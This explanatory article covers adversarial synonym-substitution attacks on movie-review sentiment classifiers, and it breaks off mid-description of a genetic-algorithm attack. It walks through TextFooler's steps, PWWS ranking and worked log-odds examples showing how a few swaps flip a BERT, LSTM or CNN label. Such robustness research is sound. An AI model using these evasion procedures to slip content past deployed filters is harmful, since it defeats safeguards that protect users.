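# Adversarial word substitutions in movie reviews: how a few changed words flip a sentiment classifier, and what that shows

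## What does a review classifier compute, and what counts as an adversarial example?

A sentiment classifier is a model that labels a text positive or negative and gives a score for each label. Researchers usually make one by training a neural network on thousands of labeled texts. Film reviews are useful for this because many include a star rating, which can serve as the label. An adversarial word substitution replaces a few words in a review with near-synonyms and reverses the classifier's label without changing the reviewer's opinion.

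*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) includes a forty-word review that opens "This movie had terrible acting, terrible plot". The paper's classifier labelled it negative, with a score of 78.0%. The attack then changed five words. Two uses of "terrible" became "horrific", a third became "horrifying", "considered" became "regarded", and "kids" became "youngsters". The classifier labelled the new version positive, with a score of 59.8%, though few readers would take it for praise.

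### The two review collections

Most of the experiments use one of two public datasets. Maas, Daly and colleagues (2011) introduced the larger one, IMDB, in *Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis*. It contains 50,000 reviews from the Internet Movie Database. They labelled reviews with a rating of 4 or less out of 10 as negative and those with 7 or more as positive, and left out everything between. Half the reviews are positive, so random guessing gets 50% right. The reviews are split evenly into training and test sets, and no film appears in both. Maas and colleagues kept the films separate because, in an older benchmark of 2,000 reviews, they found that about half the reviews in each test portion had a counterpart in the training data on the same film with the same label, so a classifier could do well by memorising the names of characters.

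Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset* page, which distributes the collection, describes the reviews as "highly polar". Because the collection leaves out lukewarm reviews, a wrong label on a lightly edited review is hard to excuse as a borderline case. Alzantot and colleagues give an average review length of 229 words, while *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) gives 215.

The second dataset, MR, consists of single sentences. Pang and Lee (2005) first used it in *Seeing stars*, which studies how to infer the number of stars a reviewer had in mind. The *Dataset Card for "rotten_tomatoes"* on Hugging Face, a company that hosts public datasets and models, lists 5,331 positive and 5,331 negative sentences from the review site Rotten Tomatoes. The card's split reserves a tenth of them for testing and another tenth for tuning, whereas Jin and colleagues trained on nine tenths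 and tested on the rest, so two accuracies reported on MR may come from different test sentences.

An MR sentence has about 20 words, so it gives a classifier less information than an IMDB review does. The strongest model that Jin and colleagues trained classified 92.2% of the IMDB test reviews correctly and 85.8% of the MR sentences. Changing one word also alters a larger share of a short text, about 5% of a typical MR sentence compared with less than half a percent of a typical IMDB review.

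### From words to a label

In *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) built a review classifier small enough to follow step by step. It uses a dictionary of 10,000 frequent words to replace each word of the review with an integer, and all words outside the dictionary share one entry. Each integer corresponds to a list of 128 numbers, called the word's vector, or embedding. A review of 71 words, the average length in their data, becomes a table of 71 rows and 128 columns.

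Words that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar vectors, but that similarity may not reflect sentiment. Maas and colleagues observed that a model trained only on which words occur together learns that "wonderful" and "amazing" are close, but not that both are strongly positive and opposite in sentiment to "terrible" and "awful". They therefore also trained their own vectors to predict star ratings.

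In the classifier of Papernot and colleagues, a recurrent layer takes the rows one after another and produces an output vector at each position. The next layer averages those vectors into one, and a last layer turns the average into two numbers, one per label. Call them *a* for positive and *b* for negative. A standard function, the softmax, converts them into prediction scores that add up to 1:

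score(positive) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

score(negative) = eᵇ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

The classifier outputs the label with the higher score. The logarithm of the positive label's score divided by the negative label's score is *a* − *b*, called the log-odds. If *a* is 2.0 and *b* is 0.7, the log-odds are 1.3 and the positive label scores 0.79. The label flips when the log-odds cross zero, where both labels score 0.5. Attackers who can see inside a model often work with *a* and *b* directly. Papernot and colleagues did so because the gradients of *a* and *b* (the rates at which they respond to small changes in the input) are more stable than those of the scores. The larger of the two numbers always belongs to the label with the higher score.

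The models that researchers have most often attacked differ in the middle step of this calculation, which turns the word vectors into a summary of the review.

- A **convolutional network** (CNN) passes small filters along the sequence of word vectors, and each filter responds to patterns in a few adjacent words. Jin and colleagues used windows of three, four and five words with 100 filters for each. The network pools the responses and hands them to the output layer, so it has no direct way to relate words that stand far apart.
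- A **long short-term memory network** (LSTM), the type that Papernot and colleagues used, goes through the review word by word and carries a memory cell along, in which it can keep or drop earlier information. Many versions run in both directions. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, also trained a variant that weights some positions more heavily than others, and found the higher weights on words such as "awesome" and "disappointed".
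- **BERT** is a much larger encoder, with 110 million parameters in the version that Jin and colleagues attacked, and it computes the vector for each word in the light of all the others. Its developers first trained it as a masked language model, which means that it learned to fill in hidden words from their context. Researchers then continue the training on labelled reviews.

The three classifiers have similar accuracy on ordinary reviews, despite their different sizes. Jin and colleagues measured test accuracies on IMDB of 89.7% for the CNN, 91.2% for the LSTM and 92.2% for BERT.

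### From altered images to altered text

The idea of an adversarial example comes from image recognition. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Given an image *x* and a wrong label *l*, they searched for the smallest change *r* that made the classifier assign *l* to *x* + *r* while keeping every pixel within its valid range. For every network and image they tried, they found a misclassified version of the image that a viewer could hardly tell from the original.

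Szegedy and colleagues' comparison with random noise shows why this was surprising. They covered images of handwritten digits with noise so heavy that the digits were hardly readable, and a network still classified 51% of them correctly. It classified none of the adversarial versions correctly, although their distortion was roughly a sixteenth as large. The direction of the change mattered far more than its size. A large share of the adversarial images also fooled networks with a different design or different training data.

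Papernot and colleagues extended the idea to recurrent networks and movie reviews. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts the way pixels can, because the dictionary holds a finite number of vectors and the points between them don't correspond to any word. Their attack therefore computed the direction in which moving a word's vector would lower the score of the current label, then substituted the dictionary word that lay closest to that direction. Changing an average of 9.18 words per review, in reviews that averaged 71.06 words, made the classifier mislabel all 2,000 reviews in the test.

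The figure is less impressive than it looks because those 2,000 reviews were the training set, on which the classifier had been perfect. Its accuracy on new reviews was only 78.21%. The attack also replaced words without regard to whether the result made sense, turning "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" into "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night". A human reader can still guess that the writer disliked the film, but the second sentence is not a paraphrase of the first. Papernot and colleagues left grammar and meaning to future work, and Alzantot and colleagues later described the edited texts as incoherent.

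Two features of language make an adversarial example harder to define for text than for images. The first is that readers can see every changed word, whereas viewers don't notice a half-percent shift in a pixel. Alzantot and colleagues concluded that the image researchers' standard of an imperceptible change does not apply to text. The second, which Xu and colleagues stress, is that one word can change the right answer. A picture of a panda with a little noise added still shows a panda, but replacing "amazing" with "awful" makes a review negative, or at least less positive, and a classifier that then changes its label is working correctly. If such swaps counted as adversarial, attacking a sentiment classifier would be trivial. Xu and colleagues add that milder swaps, such as "tolerable" for "good", can raise the same problem.

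From 2018 onwards, researchers designed attacks to preserve the text's meaning. Alzantot and colleagues allowed a replacement only if it fitted the surrounding words and lay close to the original in a set of word vectors adjusted to bring synonyms together. In 2019, Jin and colleagues introduced TextFooler, which they also tested against BERT, then a new model. In 2020, Xu and colleagues examined whether the edited texts met the conditions their makers had set, as did Morris, Lifland and colleagues in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*.

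### The formal definition and its constraints

Jin and colleagues write the definition as two conditions. Let F be the classifier, x the original review and x_adv the edited one. Then x_adv is a valid adversarial example if

F(x_adv) ≠ F(x) and Sim(x_adv, x) ≥ ε

The function Sim takes two texts and returns a similarity score between 0 and 1, and ε is the lowest score the attacker accepts. In TextFooler, an encoder turns each text into a vector, and Sim is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

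The formula does not require F(x) to be correct, so Morris and colleagues specify that the attack starts from a correctly classified input. The formula also measures similarity of meaning with a computed score, Sim, without a human reader. An encoder may well give a very high similarity score to two 200-word reviews that are the same except that one says "amazing" where the other says "awful". Both conditions would then hold even though the classifier's second answer was right.

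For this reason Jin and colleagues ask for three further properties that only people can judge. Readers should give the edited text the same label as the original, find that it means the same thing, and find that it reads as natural, grammatical English. An edit can keep the label but change the meaning. If "terrible acting" becomes "terrible lighting", readers will still call the review negative, but the complaint is different.

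Morris and colleagues generalise the definition. They define an attack by its goal, here a wrong label, and a list of constraints that an edit either meets or breaks. They sort the constraints into four kinds and illustrate each kind with an altered line of Shakespeare that violates it.

| Constraint | What it requires of the edited text | An edit of "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" that breaks it |
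|---|---|---|
| Meaning | It has the same content as the original | "winter's day" for "summer's day" |
| Grammar | It contains no new grammatical errors | "Shall I compares thee" |
| Overlap | It stays close to the original, character by character | "5umm3r's day", along with other misspellings |
| Lack of suspicion | It looks like a text that nobody has altered | "Am I gonna compare thee" |

Which of these matter depends on the attacker's goal. Someone trying to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar, but someone sharing an altered copy of an illegal document can ignore suspicion, because the recipients know about the changes and do not mind. Suspicion also depends on the setting, since a sentence that looks normal in a small child's homework may look odd in an academic paper. The link between meaning and the correct label depends on the task. For a classifier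 that separates modern from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. The link is much stronger in sentiment classification, because a review that says the same thing expresses the same opinion.

Synonym attacks aim to satisfy all four constraints at once, and some edits appear to do so. In an example from Morris and colleagues, changing "film" to "films" reversed a BERT classifier's label on the sentence "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd". One example doesn't establish how many edits pass when human readers check them.

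### What the attacker can see

The attacker changes the input to a trained model, but not the model or its training data. Security researchers call this an evasion attack. These attacks differ in how much of the model the attacker can observe.

With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, as Papernot and colleagues did. With score-based access, the attacker can only submit texts and receive prediction scores, as in the attacks by Alzantot and colleagues and by Jin and colleagues. With hard-label access, the attacker receives only the predicted label. Xu and colleagues consider hard-label access more realistic for an outsider. It also makes the attack much harder, because an attacker who sees a score drop from 0.98 to 0.91 knows that an edit helped, while one who sees only the label can't detect any progress until it flips. Many papers use "black-box"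 for both score-based and hard-label access, so the term alone doesn't specify which one an attack needs.

An attacker who lacks this access can also train a substitute model, attack that one, and try the resulting texts on the real target. This relies on a tendency that Szegedy and colleagues found with images, where adversarial examples made for one network often fooled another.

An attack differs from noise in that it uses feedback from a model, either the target or a substitute. In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) applied a fixed series of edits (misspellings, extra spaces, a polite closing phrase) to a few messages from a spam dataset. The scores from their filter, a compact relative of BERT, mostly changed only modestly, and it never let a spam message through. The test was small and the edits did not depend on the filter's responses, so the results show that the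 filter tolerates clumsy typing but are little evidence that it would resist someone who searches for the right words.

### Four measures

Researchers usually report four numbers for an attack. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts for which the attack finds a label-flipping edit within its constraints. After-attack accuracy is the classifier's accuracy after all successful edits are applied. The other two are the share of words changed and the number of queries, which are requests to the target model for a prediction.

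The first two can be converted into each other, since after-attack accuracy equals the original accuracy multiplied by one minus the success rate. When Jin and colleagues attacked BERT on a sample of IMDB reviews, its accuracy fell from 90.9% to 13.6%, a success rate of about 85%. The attack changed 6.1% of the words on average, or about 13 words in a 215-word review, and needed 1,134 queries per review.

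Comparing such numbers across papers takes some care, because papers differ in which attacks they measure and how much editing they allow. Xu and colleagues compute text overlap and fluency only for successful attacks, because a failed attack may leave the text unchanged and so make the average look better. Alzantot and colleagues cut the IMDB reviews to 100 words and counted an attack as a failure if it had to change more than 20% of the words. They note that a higher limit would have raised the success rate and lowered the quality of the edited reviews.

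## How do a few changed words move the score past the point where the label flips?

The five swaps that Alzantot and colleagues made in the "terrible acting" review took the classifier from 78.0% negative to 59.8% positive. For a negative review it is easiest to count the log-odds towards the negative label:

before: ln(0.780 / 0.220) = 1.27

after: ln(0.402 / 0.598) = −0.40

Before rounding, the shift is 1.66, or 0.33 a word on average. Some swaps probably moved the score much more than others. If each had contributed the same amount, four would have been enough, since 4 × 0.33 exceeds the 1.27 needed to flip the label. The paper does not give the score after each swap, and the search picks the positions to change partly at random, so replacing "kids" with "youngsters" may have had no effect or caused most of the shift.

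The paper's supplement gives scores for three more edited reviews, and the same arithmetic applies to them. All the shifts are towards the wrong label.

| Words that the attack replaced | Before | After | Shift in log-odds | Shift per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "terrible" (three times), "considered", "kids" | 78.0% negative | 59.8% positive | 1.66 | 0.33 |
| "quite", "honestly", "probably" | 78% positive | 59.9% negative | 1.67 | 0.56 |
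| Nine words, among them "dopey", "silly" and "stupid" | 74.30% negative | 51.03% positive | 1.10 | 0.12 |
| "trite" | 50.53% negative | 63.04% positive | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Replacing "trite" with "petty" moved the log-odds more than four times as far as the average swap in the nine-word edit. The researchers chose to print these four successes, so the figures do not give a typical rate.

### When one word is enough

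The "trite" review needed only one swap because its log-odds started at 0.02, so close to zero that almost any shift toward the other label would have flipped it. The swap shifted the log-odds by 0.56. The same shift would have left the "terrible" review at 67% negative.

A one-word flip can therefore come from a review near the boundary or from a word with a large effect. Using a stricter version of TextFooler, Morris and colleagues flipped a label from negative to positive by changing "Skip the film" to "Skip the films". They printed the labels without the scores, so either explanation is possible. The plural doesn't change the advice, so the flip is an error however small the margin was.

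*Geometry matters* (2020) ranks reviews by how sharply the classifier's output responds to small changes in the input, then compares the two extremes. The most sensitive reviews mixed positive and negative words, and replacing one or two words changed their label. Irrelevant words such as "nuclear", "get" and "an" also strongly influenced the output for these reviews. The least sensitive reviews contained plain praise such as "Excellent direction, clever plot and gripping story". Their label stayed the same even when the researchers replaced four or more of the most influential words with antonyms, which might well have changed a human reader's verdict.

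### Why a confident score hardly moves at first

With two labels, the softmax reduces to a function called the sigmoid. If *z* is the log-odds for a label, its score is

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The curve is S-shaped, steep where *z* is near zero and almost flat at both ends. Its slope is p(1 − p), where p is the score, so it is 0.25 at a score of 50%, 0.17 at 78% and 0.0024 at 99.76%.

In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) asked 43 crowdworkers to attack a version of RoBERTa further trained on IMDB. RoBERTa is a successor of BERT with the same basic design. The workers replaced single words in a web interface that showed the classifier's new output after each submission. The paper's picture of the interface shows a real review that calls a film "dreadful, boring" and is scored 99.76% negative.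 At the second iteration, the interface displays a notice that the label has not changed. The log-odds are about 6.0, nearly five times those of the "terrible" review.

Suppose that each swap in this review shifted the log-odds by 0.33, the average from the "terrible" review. The first swap would lower the score from 99.76% to 99.67%, both of which round to 100%. After ten swaps the score would still be 93.7%, although it would be more than halfway to the boundary in log-odds. Five more would lower it to 73.9%, and the nineteenth would flip the label, at 42.8%. Near the boundary, a single swap of this size moves the score by about eight percentage points.

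In real attacks, the steps are unequal. Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022), in *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, re-examined the crowdworkers' attempts and found that the average change in score was largest in the first few edits and dropped sharply after the sixth. This is consistent with the sigmoid, although it looks like the reverse of what the curve predicts. The curve determines only how much a given shift in log-odds changes the score, not which shifts come first. The workers could see which words mattered most to the classifier and may have started with the promising ones. They also had to submit at least 15 versions of each review, so those who succeeded early kept editing beyond the boundary, where the curve flattens again. An average over reviews with different starting scores cannot separate these effects.

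### Two harmless swaps that flip the label together

A small additive model shows how edits accumulate. It gives each word a fixed weight towards the negative label and adds the weights to get the log-odds of that label. All the numbers are invented. The review is "A tedious plot and clumsy dialogue, but a lovely soundtrack".

| Word | Weight | Replacement | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| tedious | +0.9 | wearisome | +0.4 |
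| clumsy | +0.7 | awkward | +0.1 |
| lovely | −1.0 | none | |
| all other words together | +0.2 | none | |

The original weights add up to 0.8, which gives a score of 69% for negative. With "wearisome" alone, the sum is 0.3 and the score is 57%. With "awkward" alone, the sum is 0.2 and the score is 55%. Someone who tested each synonym separately would therefore not see the label change. With both synonyms, the sum is −0.3, the score falls to 43%, and the label flips.

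"Wearisome" and "awkward" still push the score towards the negative label, but less strongly than the words they replace, so the untouched "lovely" now outweighs them and the label flips. In a long review, an attacker can combine many small reductions like these.

Real networks combine words in ways a sum cannot reproduce. In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) measured this by extending an existing method, which divides a model's output among the input words by following the gradients along a path from a neutral input to the actual text. They applied the method to its own result to measure how much the presence of one word changes the credit another word receives. In a purely additive model, every such interaction is zero.

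Janizek and colleagues compared two classifiers on the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, labelled it positive with a score of 98.2%, and their method found a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A convolutional network trained from scratch labelled it negative with a score of 97.6%, and mostly picked up negative pairs such as "movie bad". DistilBERT had also learned to treat "painfully" as favourable in "painfully funny". A synonym swap can break up such a pair, so its effect may depend on an unchanged neighbouring word.

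Some networks come closer to simply adding up word scores. *Unraveling Feature Extraction Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2023) found that in a model built on self-attention, the mechanism BERT uses to relate words to one another, the polarity of a negated phrase was largely a linear combination of the polarities of its words. "Not" had a negative score, so putting it before a negative adjective made the phrase more negative. The paper reports similar patterns in a convolutional network and in a Transformer, the family to which BERT belongs. A model that multiplies word representations handled these phrases better.

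Janizek and colleagues also found saturation in DistilBERT, meaning that each negative adjective affected the result less when a sentence attached several to the same noun. If the LSTM of Alzantot and colleagues behaved the same way, replacing the first "terrible" would have changed the score little while two others remained, and the later replacements would have changed it more. This is a guess, because the review's three adjectives describe three different nouns and an LSTM is a different type of network from DistilBERT.

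Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack*, used synonym swaps to attack a BERT classifier trained on IMDB. They started from a text with a negative-class score of 0.00002432. One swap alone raised the score to 0.00002724. Another, which brought in the word "cinema", alone raised it to 0.00002664, and the two together raised it to 0.00003141. In log-odds, the first swap added 0.11 by itself and 0.16 after the "cinema" swap, whereas an additive model would give 0.11 both times. Liu and colleagues use the case to prove that swaps do not always bring diminishing returns. The classifier was so confident that the text started 10.6 from the boundary in log-odds, and the two swaps moved it only 0.26 closer.

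### The importance score

An attacker who sees only prediction scores cannot look up how much weight the classifier gives each word. The attacker usually estimates a word's influence by deleting it, submitting the shortened text and recording how much the score falls. Jin and colleagues call this drop the word's importance score and use it in TextFooler to decide which words to replace first.

Let F_Y(X) be the score that the classifier gives to label Y for text X, where Y is the original prediction. If the label is still Y after the deletion of word *w*, the importance of *w* is the drop in the score:

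I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w)

If the deletion changes the label to another one, Z, the formula adds the rise in the score for Z:

I(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w)] + [F_Z(X without w) − F_Z(X)]

The invented review illustrates both cases. Deleting "clumsy" lowers the log-odds from 0.8 to 0.1 and the negative score from 0.690 to 0.525. The label stays negative, so the importance of "clumsy" is the drop in the negative score, 0.165. Deleting "tedious" lowers the log-odds to −0.1 and the negative score to 0.475, which flips the label. Its importance is 0.430, because the negative score falls by 0.215 and the positive score rises by the same amount. With only two labels, the second formula always doubles the drop, which is why "tedious" ranks so far ahead of "clumsy" although their weights, 0.9 and 0.7, are close. The importance of "lovely" is negative (−0.168) because deleting it raises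 the negative score.

The importance score measures how far the classifier's output moves when a word is deleted. Replacing the word with a synonym may move the output nearly as far, or much less. In the invented review, "tedious" has a higher importance score than "clumsy", but replacing "clumsy" shifts the log-odds by 0.6, while replacing "tedious" shifts them by 0.5. Deleting one word at a time can also underrate words that repeat each other, for the reason Janizek and colleagues found with piled-up adjectives.

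Other researchers use slight variants. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues replace the word with a placeholder for an unknown word, which keeps the text the same length, and call the resulting difference the word's saliency. Their interface coloured each word by its saliency.

Jin and colleagues tested how much the ranking contributes by removing it. They attacked BERT on the single-sentence MR reviews, changed the same share of words (16.7%) and chose replacements in the same way, but picked the words to replace at random. BERT's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 68.3%, whereas the normal attack lowered it to 11.5%. Most synonym swaps at random positions are evidently harmless to BERT, and a small number of positions account for most of the lost accuracy.

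Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues printed a review that shows the same thing on a small scale. It calls a film one of "the dullest movies" the writer has ever seen. A crowdworker and three attack programs each replaced "dullest", and the classifier labelled all four versions positive. The replacements were "simplest", "neatest", "deepest" and the non-word "liest", though "neatest" is hardly a synonym of "dullest". The attack of Alzantot and colleagues kept "dullest" and changed four other words in the passage, including "movies" to "cinema", and the label stayed negative. The paper prints only an excerpt, so other words in the review may also have changed.

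Across all the crowdworkers' attempts, importance had a weaker influence. Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin found that the average saliency of the replaced words had a correlation of 0.26 with the success of the attempt, and that saliency had a correlation of 0.12 with the fall in the score at each step. A person who removes an important word still has to find a replacement with the same meaning that the classifier weighs differently.

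### Which kinds of word attackers replace

Designers of early attacks assumed that opinion words would matter most. *TextDecepter* (2020), an attack that has access only to the classifier's predicted labels, ranks adjectives, verbs and adverbs above nouns for sentiment classifiers, and adjectives above adverbs. In its example, "The movie was very bad", "bad" carries the sentiment and "very" strengthens it. *Towards Crafting Text Adversarial Samples* (Samanta and Mehta, 2017) treats adverbs separately. Its program deletes an adverb that contributes strongly to the label, and looks for replacements in other cases.

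The four reviews from Alzantot and colleagues partly fit the assumption. Of their 18 changed words, eight are derogatory adjectives ("terrible", "trite", "dopey", "silly" and "stupid") and five are adverbs, such as "actually" and "probably". The other five are "considered", "watched", "kids", "sort" and "though", which express no opinion of a film. The attack flipped the label of one review by changing three adverbs, replacing "quite honestly" with "utterly frankly" and "probably" with "presumably". The classifier labelled the result negative even though it still contained "worthwhile", "clever", "funny" and "great".

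Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin counted such words on a larger scale. They took edits of 170 IMDB reviews by the crowdworkers and by four programs, including TextFooler and the attack of Alzantot and colleagues, and kept only those in which other readers still recognised the original sentiment. They looked up each replaced word in a standard sentiment lexicon, a list of words with positive or negative values. Only 22.9% of the words that people replaced had such a value, and for the programs the share ranged from 16.5% to 21.8%.

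Attacks may still favour sentiment words. The paper doesn't give the share of such words in unedited reviews, and if it is well below a fifth, the attacks do favour them. A lexicon also misses words that are critical only in context, such as "contrived" applied to a plot. The more telling result is that successful and unsuccessful edits did not differ significantly in their share of sentiment words, so concentrating on those words did not noticeably help an attack.

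The replacements were often more neutral than the originals. Of the words TextFooler removed, 19.8% had a sentiment value, compared with 14.2% of the words it inserted. For BAE, an attack that uses a masked language model to propose the new words, the figures were 16.5% and 4.3%. Both programs thus reduced the number of recognisable opinion words in the text, which is consistent with the invented example, where weaker criticism replaces stronger criticism.

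Evidence on parts of speech is thinner. *Evaluating Text Classification Robustness to Part-of-Speech Adversarial Examples* (2024) deleted random words from reviews and recorded which deletions fooled a convolutional network. Nouns and verbs were the most frequent among these, followed by pronouns and adjectives. But nouns and verbs are among the most common words in any text, so random deletion hits them more often, and the ranking partly reflects this. A deletion can also remove information that a synonym would keep.

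Which words an attack replaces also depends on the task. In *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2020), an attack on a news topic classifier made 64% of its replacements on nouns, presumably because names and technical terms reveal the topic. Nouns in a film review mostly describe what the film is about, but attacks on sentiment classifiers replace them too. In one example, TextFooler flipped an LSTM's label by changing "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully". "Situations" is no more positive or negative than "circumstances", and the published scores do not show how much that one word contributed.

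## How does an attack choose the words to change and their replacements?

TextFooler's sentence about "contrived situations" has eight words besides function words such as "the" and "in". If each can stay as it is or be replaced by any of 50 candidates, the sentence has 51⁸ possible versions, about 46 trillion. No attacker can submit them all. Liu and colleagues point out that finding the best combination is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows a method that solves every case efficiently. Attackers therefore settle for a combination that flips the label. TextFooler needs an average of 126 queries against an LSTM on sentences of this kind.

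*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes every attack as a combination of four parts, and a survey, *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021), adopts the same scheme. The goal defines which output counts as success. The transformation supplies possible replacements for each word. Constraints rule some of these out, and a search method determines which of the remaining swaps to try and which to keep.

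In one example, TextFooler changes "Perfect performance by the actor" to "Spotless performance by the actor", and a BERT classifier's output goes from 99% positive to 100% negative. The attack aimed for any label other than positive. "Spotless" was a candidate because its vector is close to that of "perfect", and it met the constraints, such as being an adjective like "perfect". The search selected "perfect" as the word to replace and "spotless" as the replacement.

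The parts of an attack are largely interchangeable. Liu and colleagues stress that the search does not depend on where the candidate replacements come from, so an attacker can combine any search method with any source of candidates. Most published attacks reuse several existing parts and add one or two new ones.

### TextFooler step by step

Jin and colleagues designed TextFooler for an attacker who sees prediction scores but not gradients. The algorithm runs as follows.

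1. Delete each word in turn, submit the shortened text, and compute the word's importance score.
2. Sort the words from most to least important, and drop stop words such as "the", "when" and "none", because replacing them tends to break the grammar.
3. Take the most important word that remains. Find the 50 words with the closest vectors in a set of counter-fitted embeddings, and discard any whose cosine similarity to the original word is too low.
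4. Discard candidates that belong to a different part of speech, according to an automatic tagger.
5. Put each remaining candidate into the text and compute the sentence similarity, using a model called the Universal Sentence Encoder. Discard candidates that score below a threshold.
6. Submit the surviving versions to the classifier. If any of them flips the label, return the one most similar to the original text and stop.
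7. If none does, keep the candidate that lowers the original label's score the most, provided that it lowers it at all. Return to step 3 with the next word. If no words remain, the attack has failed.

Step 3 uses counter-fitted embeddings, which bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart, because ordinary word vectors mostly reflect shared contexts. *Adversarial Attack on Sentiment Classification* (Tsai, Yang and Chen, 2019) describes a similar attack that also checks part of speech but uses ordinary vectors. It changed the opening of one review from "as long as you go into this movie knowing that it's terrible" to "as long as you leave into this blockbuster telling whether it's horrendous". "Go" and "leave" are both verbs and occur in similar sentences, but they don't mean the same thing.

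Accounts differ on how strict step 3 is. The text of Jin and colleagues' paper sets the minimum word similarity at 0.7, while *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) gives it as 0.5. These values correspond to angles of about 46 and 60 degrees between word vectors, so the lower threshold admits noticeably looser synonyms. For sentence similarity, Hauser and colleagues give a minimum cosine of 0.878, which they converted from an official value of 0.841 on a scale that measures the angle itself. Both values describe the same limit, an angle of about 29 degrees, but a reader who took 0.841 for a cosine would think the attack is more permissive than it is.

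Jin and colleagues also describe step 5 in two ways. In their prose, the attack compares each new version with the original text. In their pseudocode, it compares each new version with the text as edited so far, and uses the original only for the final choice in step 6. Under the pseudocode, ten swaps could each pass the check but together take the text well below the threshold.

The sentence filter does remove some poor candidates. In the phrase "their computer animated faces are very expressive", TextFooler replaced "expressive" with "affective". Without the filter, it chose "diction", so the part-of-speech check can miss a noun in an adjective's place. The search was also easier without the filter. Against BERT on IMDB, TextFooler changed 4.0% of the words instead of 6.1% and used 884 queries per review instead of 1,134.

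### Tracing the attack on one sentence

The sentence "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality" has twelve words. TextFooler submits the full sentence to the classifier, then twelve shortened versions, each with one word deleted. It excludes "the", "in", "are" and "from" as stop words. Each of the eight remaining words has up to 50 candidate replacements, so the rest of the search takes at most 400 queries.

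Jin and colleagues published the original and final sentences, but not the scores in between or the order of the swaps. Suppose "contrived" ranked first, "situations" second and "totally" third. The attack looks up the neighbours of "contrived", filters them, and submits the sentence once with each remaining candidate. The classifier still labels every version negative, but "engineered" lowers the negative score the most, so the attack keeps it. The attack then tests replacements for "situations" in the sentence that already contains "engineered", and keeps "circumstances" for the same reason. At least one replacement for "totally" turns the label positive. Of those that do, the attack chooses "fully" because it leaves the sentence most similar to the original, though another may have moved the score further.

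The attack left "impossibly" and "estranged" unchanged, although both sound critical. Given the algorithm, each word either ranked below the last word that the attack replaced or had no permitted replacement that lowered the negative score.

By the published averages, ranking the words of an MR sentence takes about 20 of the 126 queries. The attack changes 14.9% of the words, or about three per sentence, which leaves at most about 35 queries for each changed word. The filters evidently remove many of the 50 neighbours before they reach the classifier.

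### Weighing each word by its best synonym

TextFooler ranks words before it looks at their replacements, so it can spend queries on an important word that has no useful synonym. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, avoid this by testing the synonyms first. Their attack, PWWS, computes two quantities for each word *i*. One is the word's saliency S(i), the drop in the correct label's score when a placeholder replaces it. The other quantity, ΔP(i), is the largest drop that any of the word's synonyms causes. The attack then ranks the words by

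H(i) = softmax(S)ᵢ × ΔP(i)

where the softmax turns all the saliencies into positive weights that add up to 1. PWWS goes down this ranking and inserts each word's best synonym until the label flips.

TextFooler and PWWS can replace words in different orders, as the invented review "A tedious plot and clumsy dialogue, but a lovely soundtrack" shows. TextFooler would start with "tedious", which has the higher importance score. For PWWS, if the placeholder carries no weight, the saliency is 0.215 for "tedious" and 0.165 for "clumsy". The softmax therefore gives "tedious" a weight only e^(0.215 − 0.165) = 1.05 times that of "clumsy". Replacing "tedious" with "wearisome" lowers the negative score by 0.116, and replacing "clumsy" with "awkward" lowers it by 0.140. PWWS multiplies each word's weight by this drop and replaces "clumsy" first because its product is larger.

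Saliency has a modest influence in this formula. Even a saliency difference of 0.5 between two words multiplies the weight by only 1.65, so the effect of the best synonym usually determines the order. PWWS also measures each synonym's effect in the otherwise unchanged review, so the ranking doesn't account for cases where one swap alters the effect of another, as in the BERT example with "cinema".

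Ren and colleagues compared PWWS with methods that use the same WordNet synonyms but replace words in a simpler order, so the differences come from the search alone. The table shows the share of words each method replaced in IMDB reviews.

| Order of replacement | CNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Random words, random synonyms | 22.01% | 17.77% |
| Reading order, best synonym | 15.06% | 4.34% |
| Saliency, best synonym | 14.38% | 4.68% |
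| PWWS | 3.81% | 3.38% |

Saliency alone was hardly better than working through the review's words in order, and on the LSTM it was slightly worse.

### Keeping many versions at once

TextFooler and PWWS search greedily, making one replacement at a time and never undoing it. Alzantot and colleagues instead used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of 60 edited versions of a review and improves them over at most 20 rounds, called generations.

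A routine named Perturb makes each swap. It picks a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings and skipping common articles and prepositions. From the word's eight nearest neighbours within a fixed distance, it keeps the four that best fit the surrounding words according to a language model. It tries each of the four in the review, submits the results to the classifier, and keeps the word that gives the wrong label the highest score.

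The attack applies Perturb to the original review 60 times to create the first population. It then repeats these steps:

1. Find the version with the highest score for the wrong label. If the classifier now assigns that label, stop.
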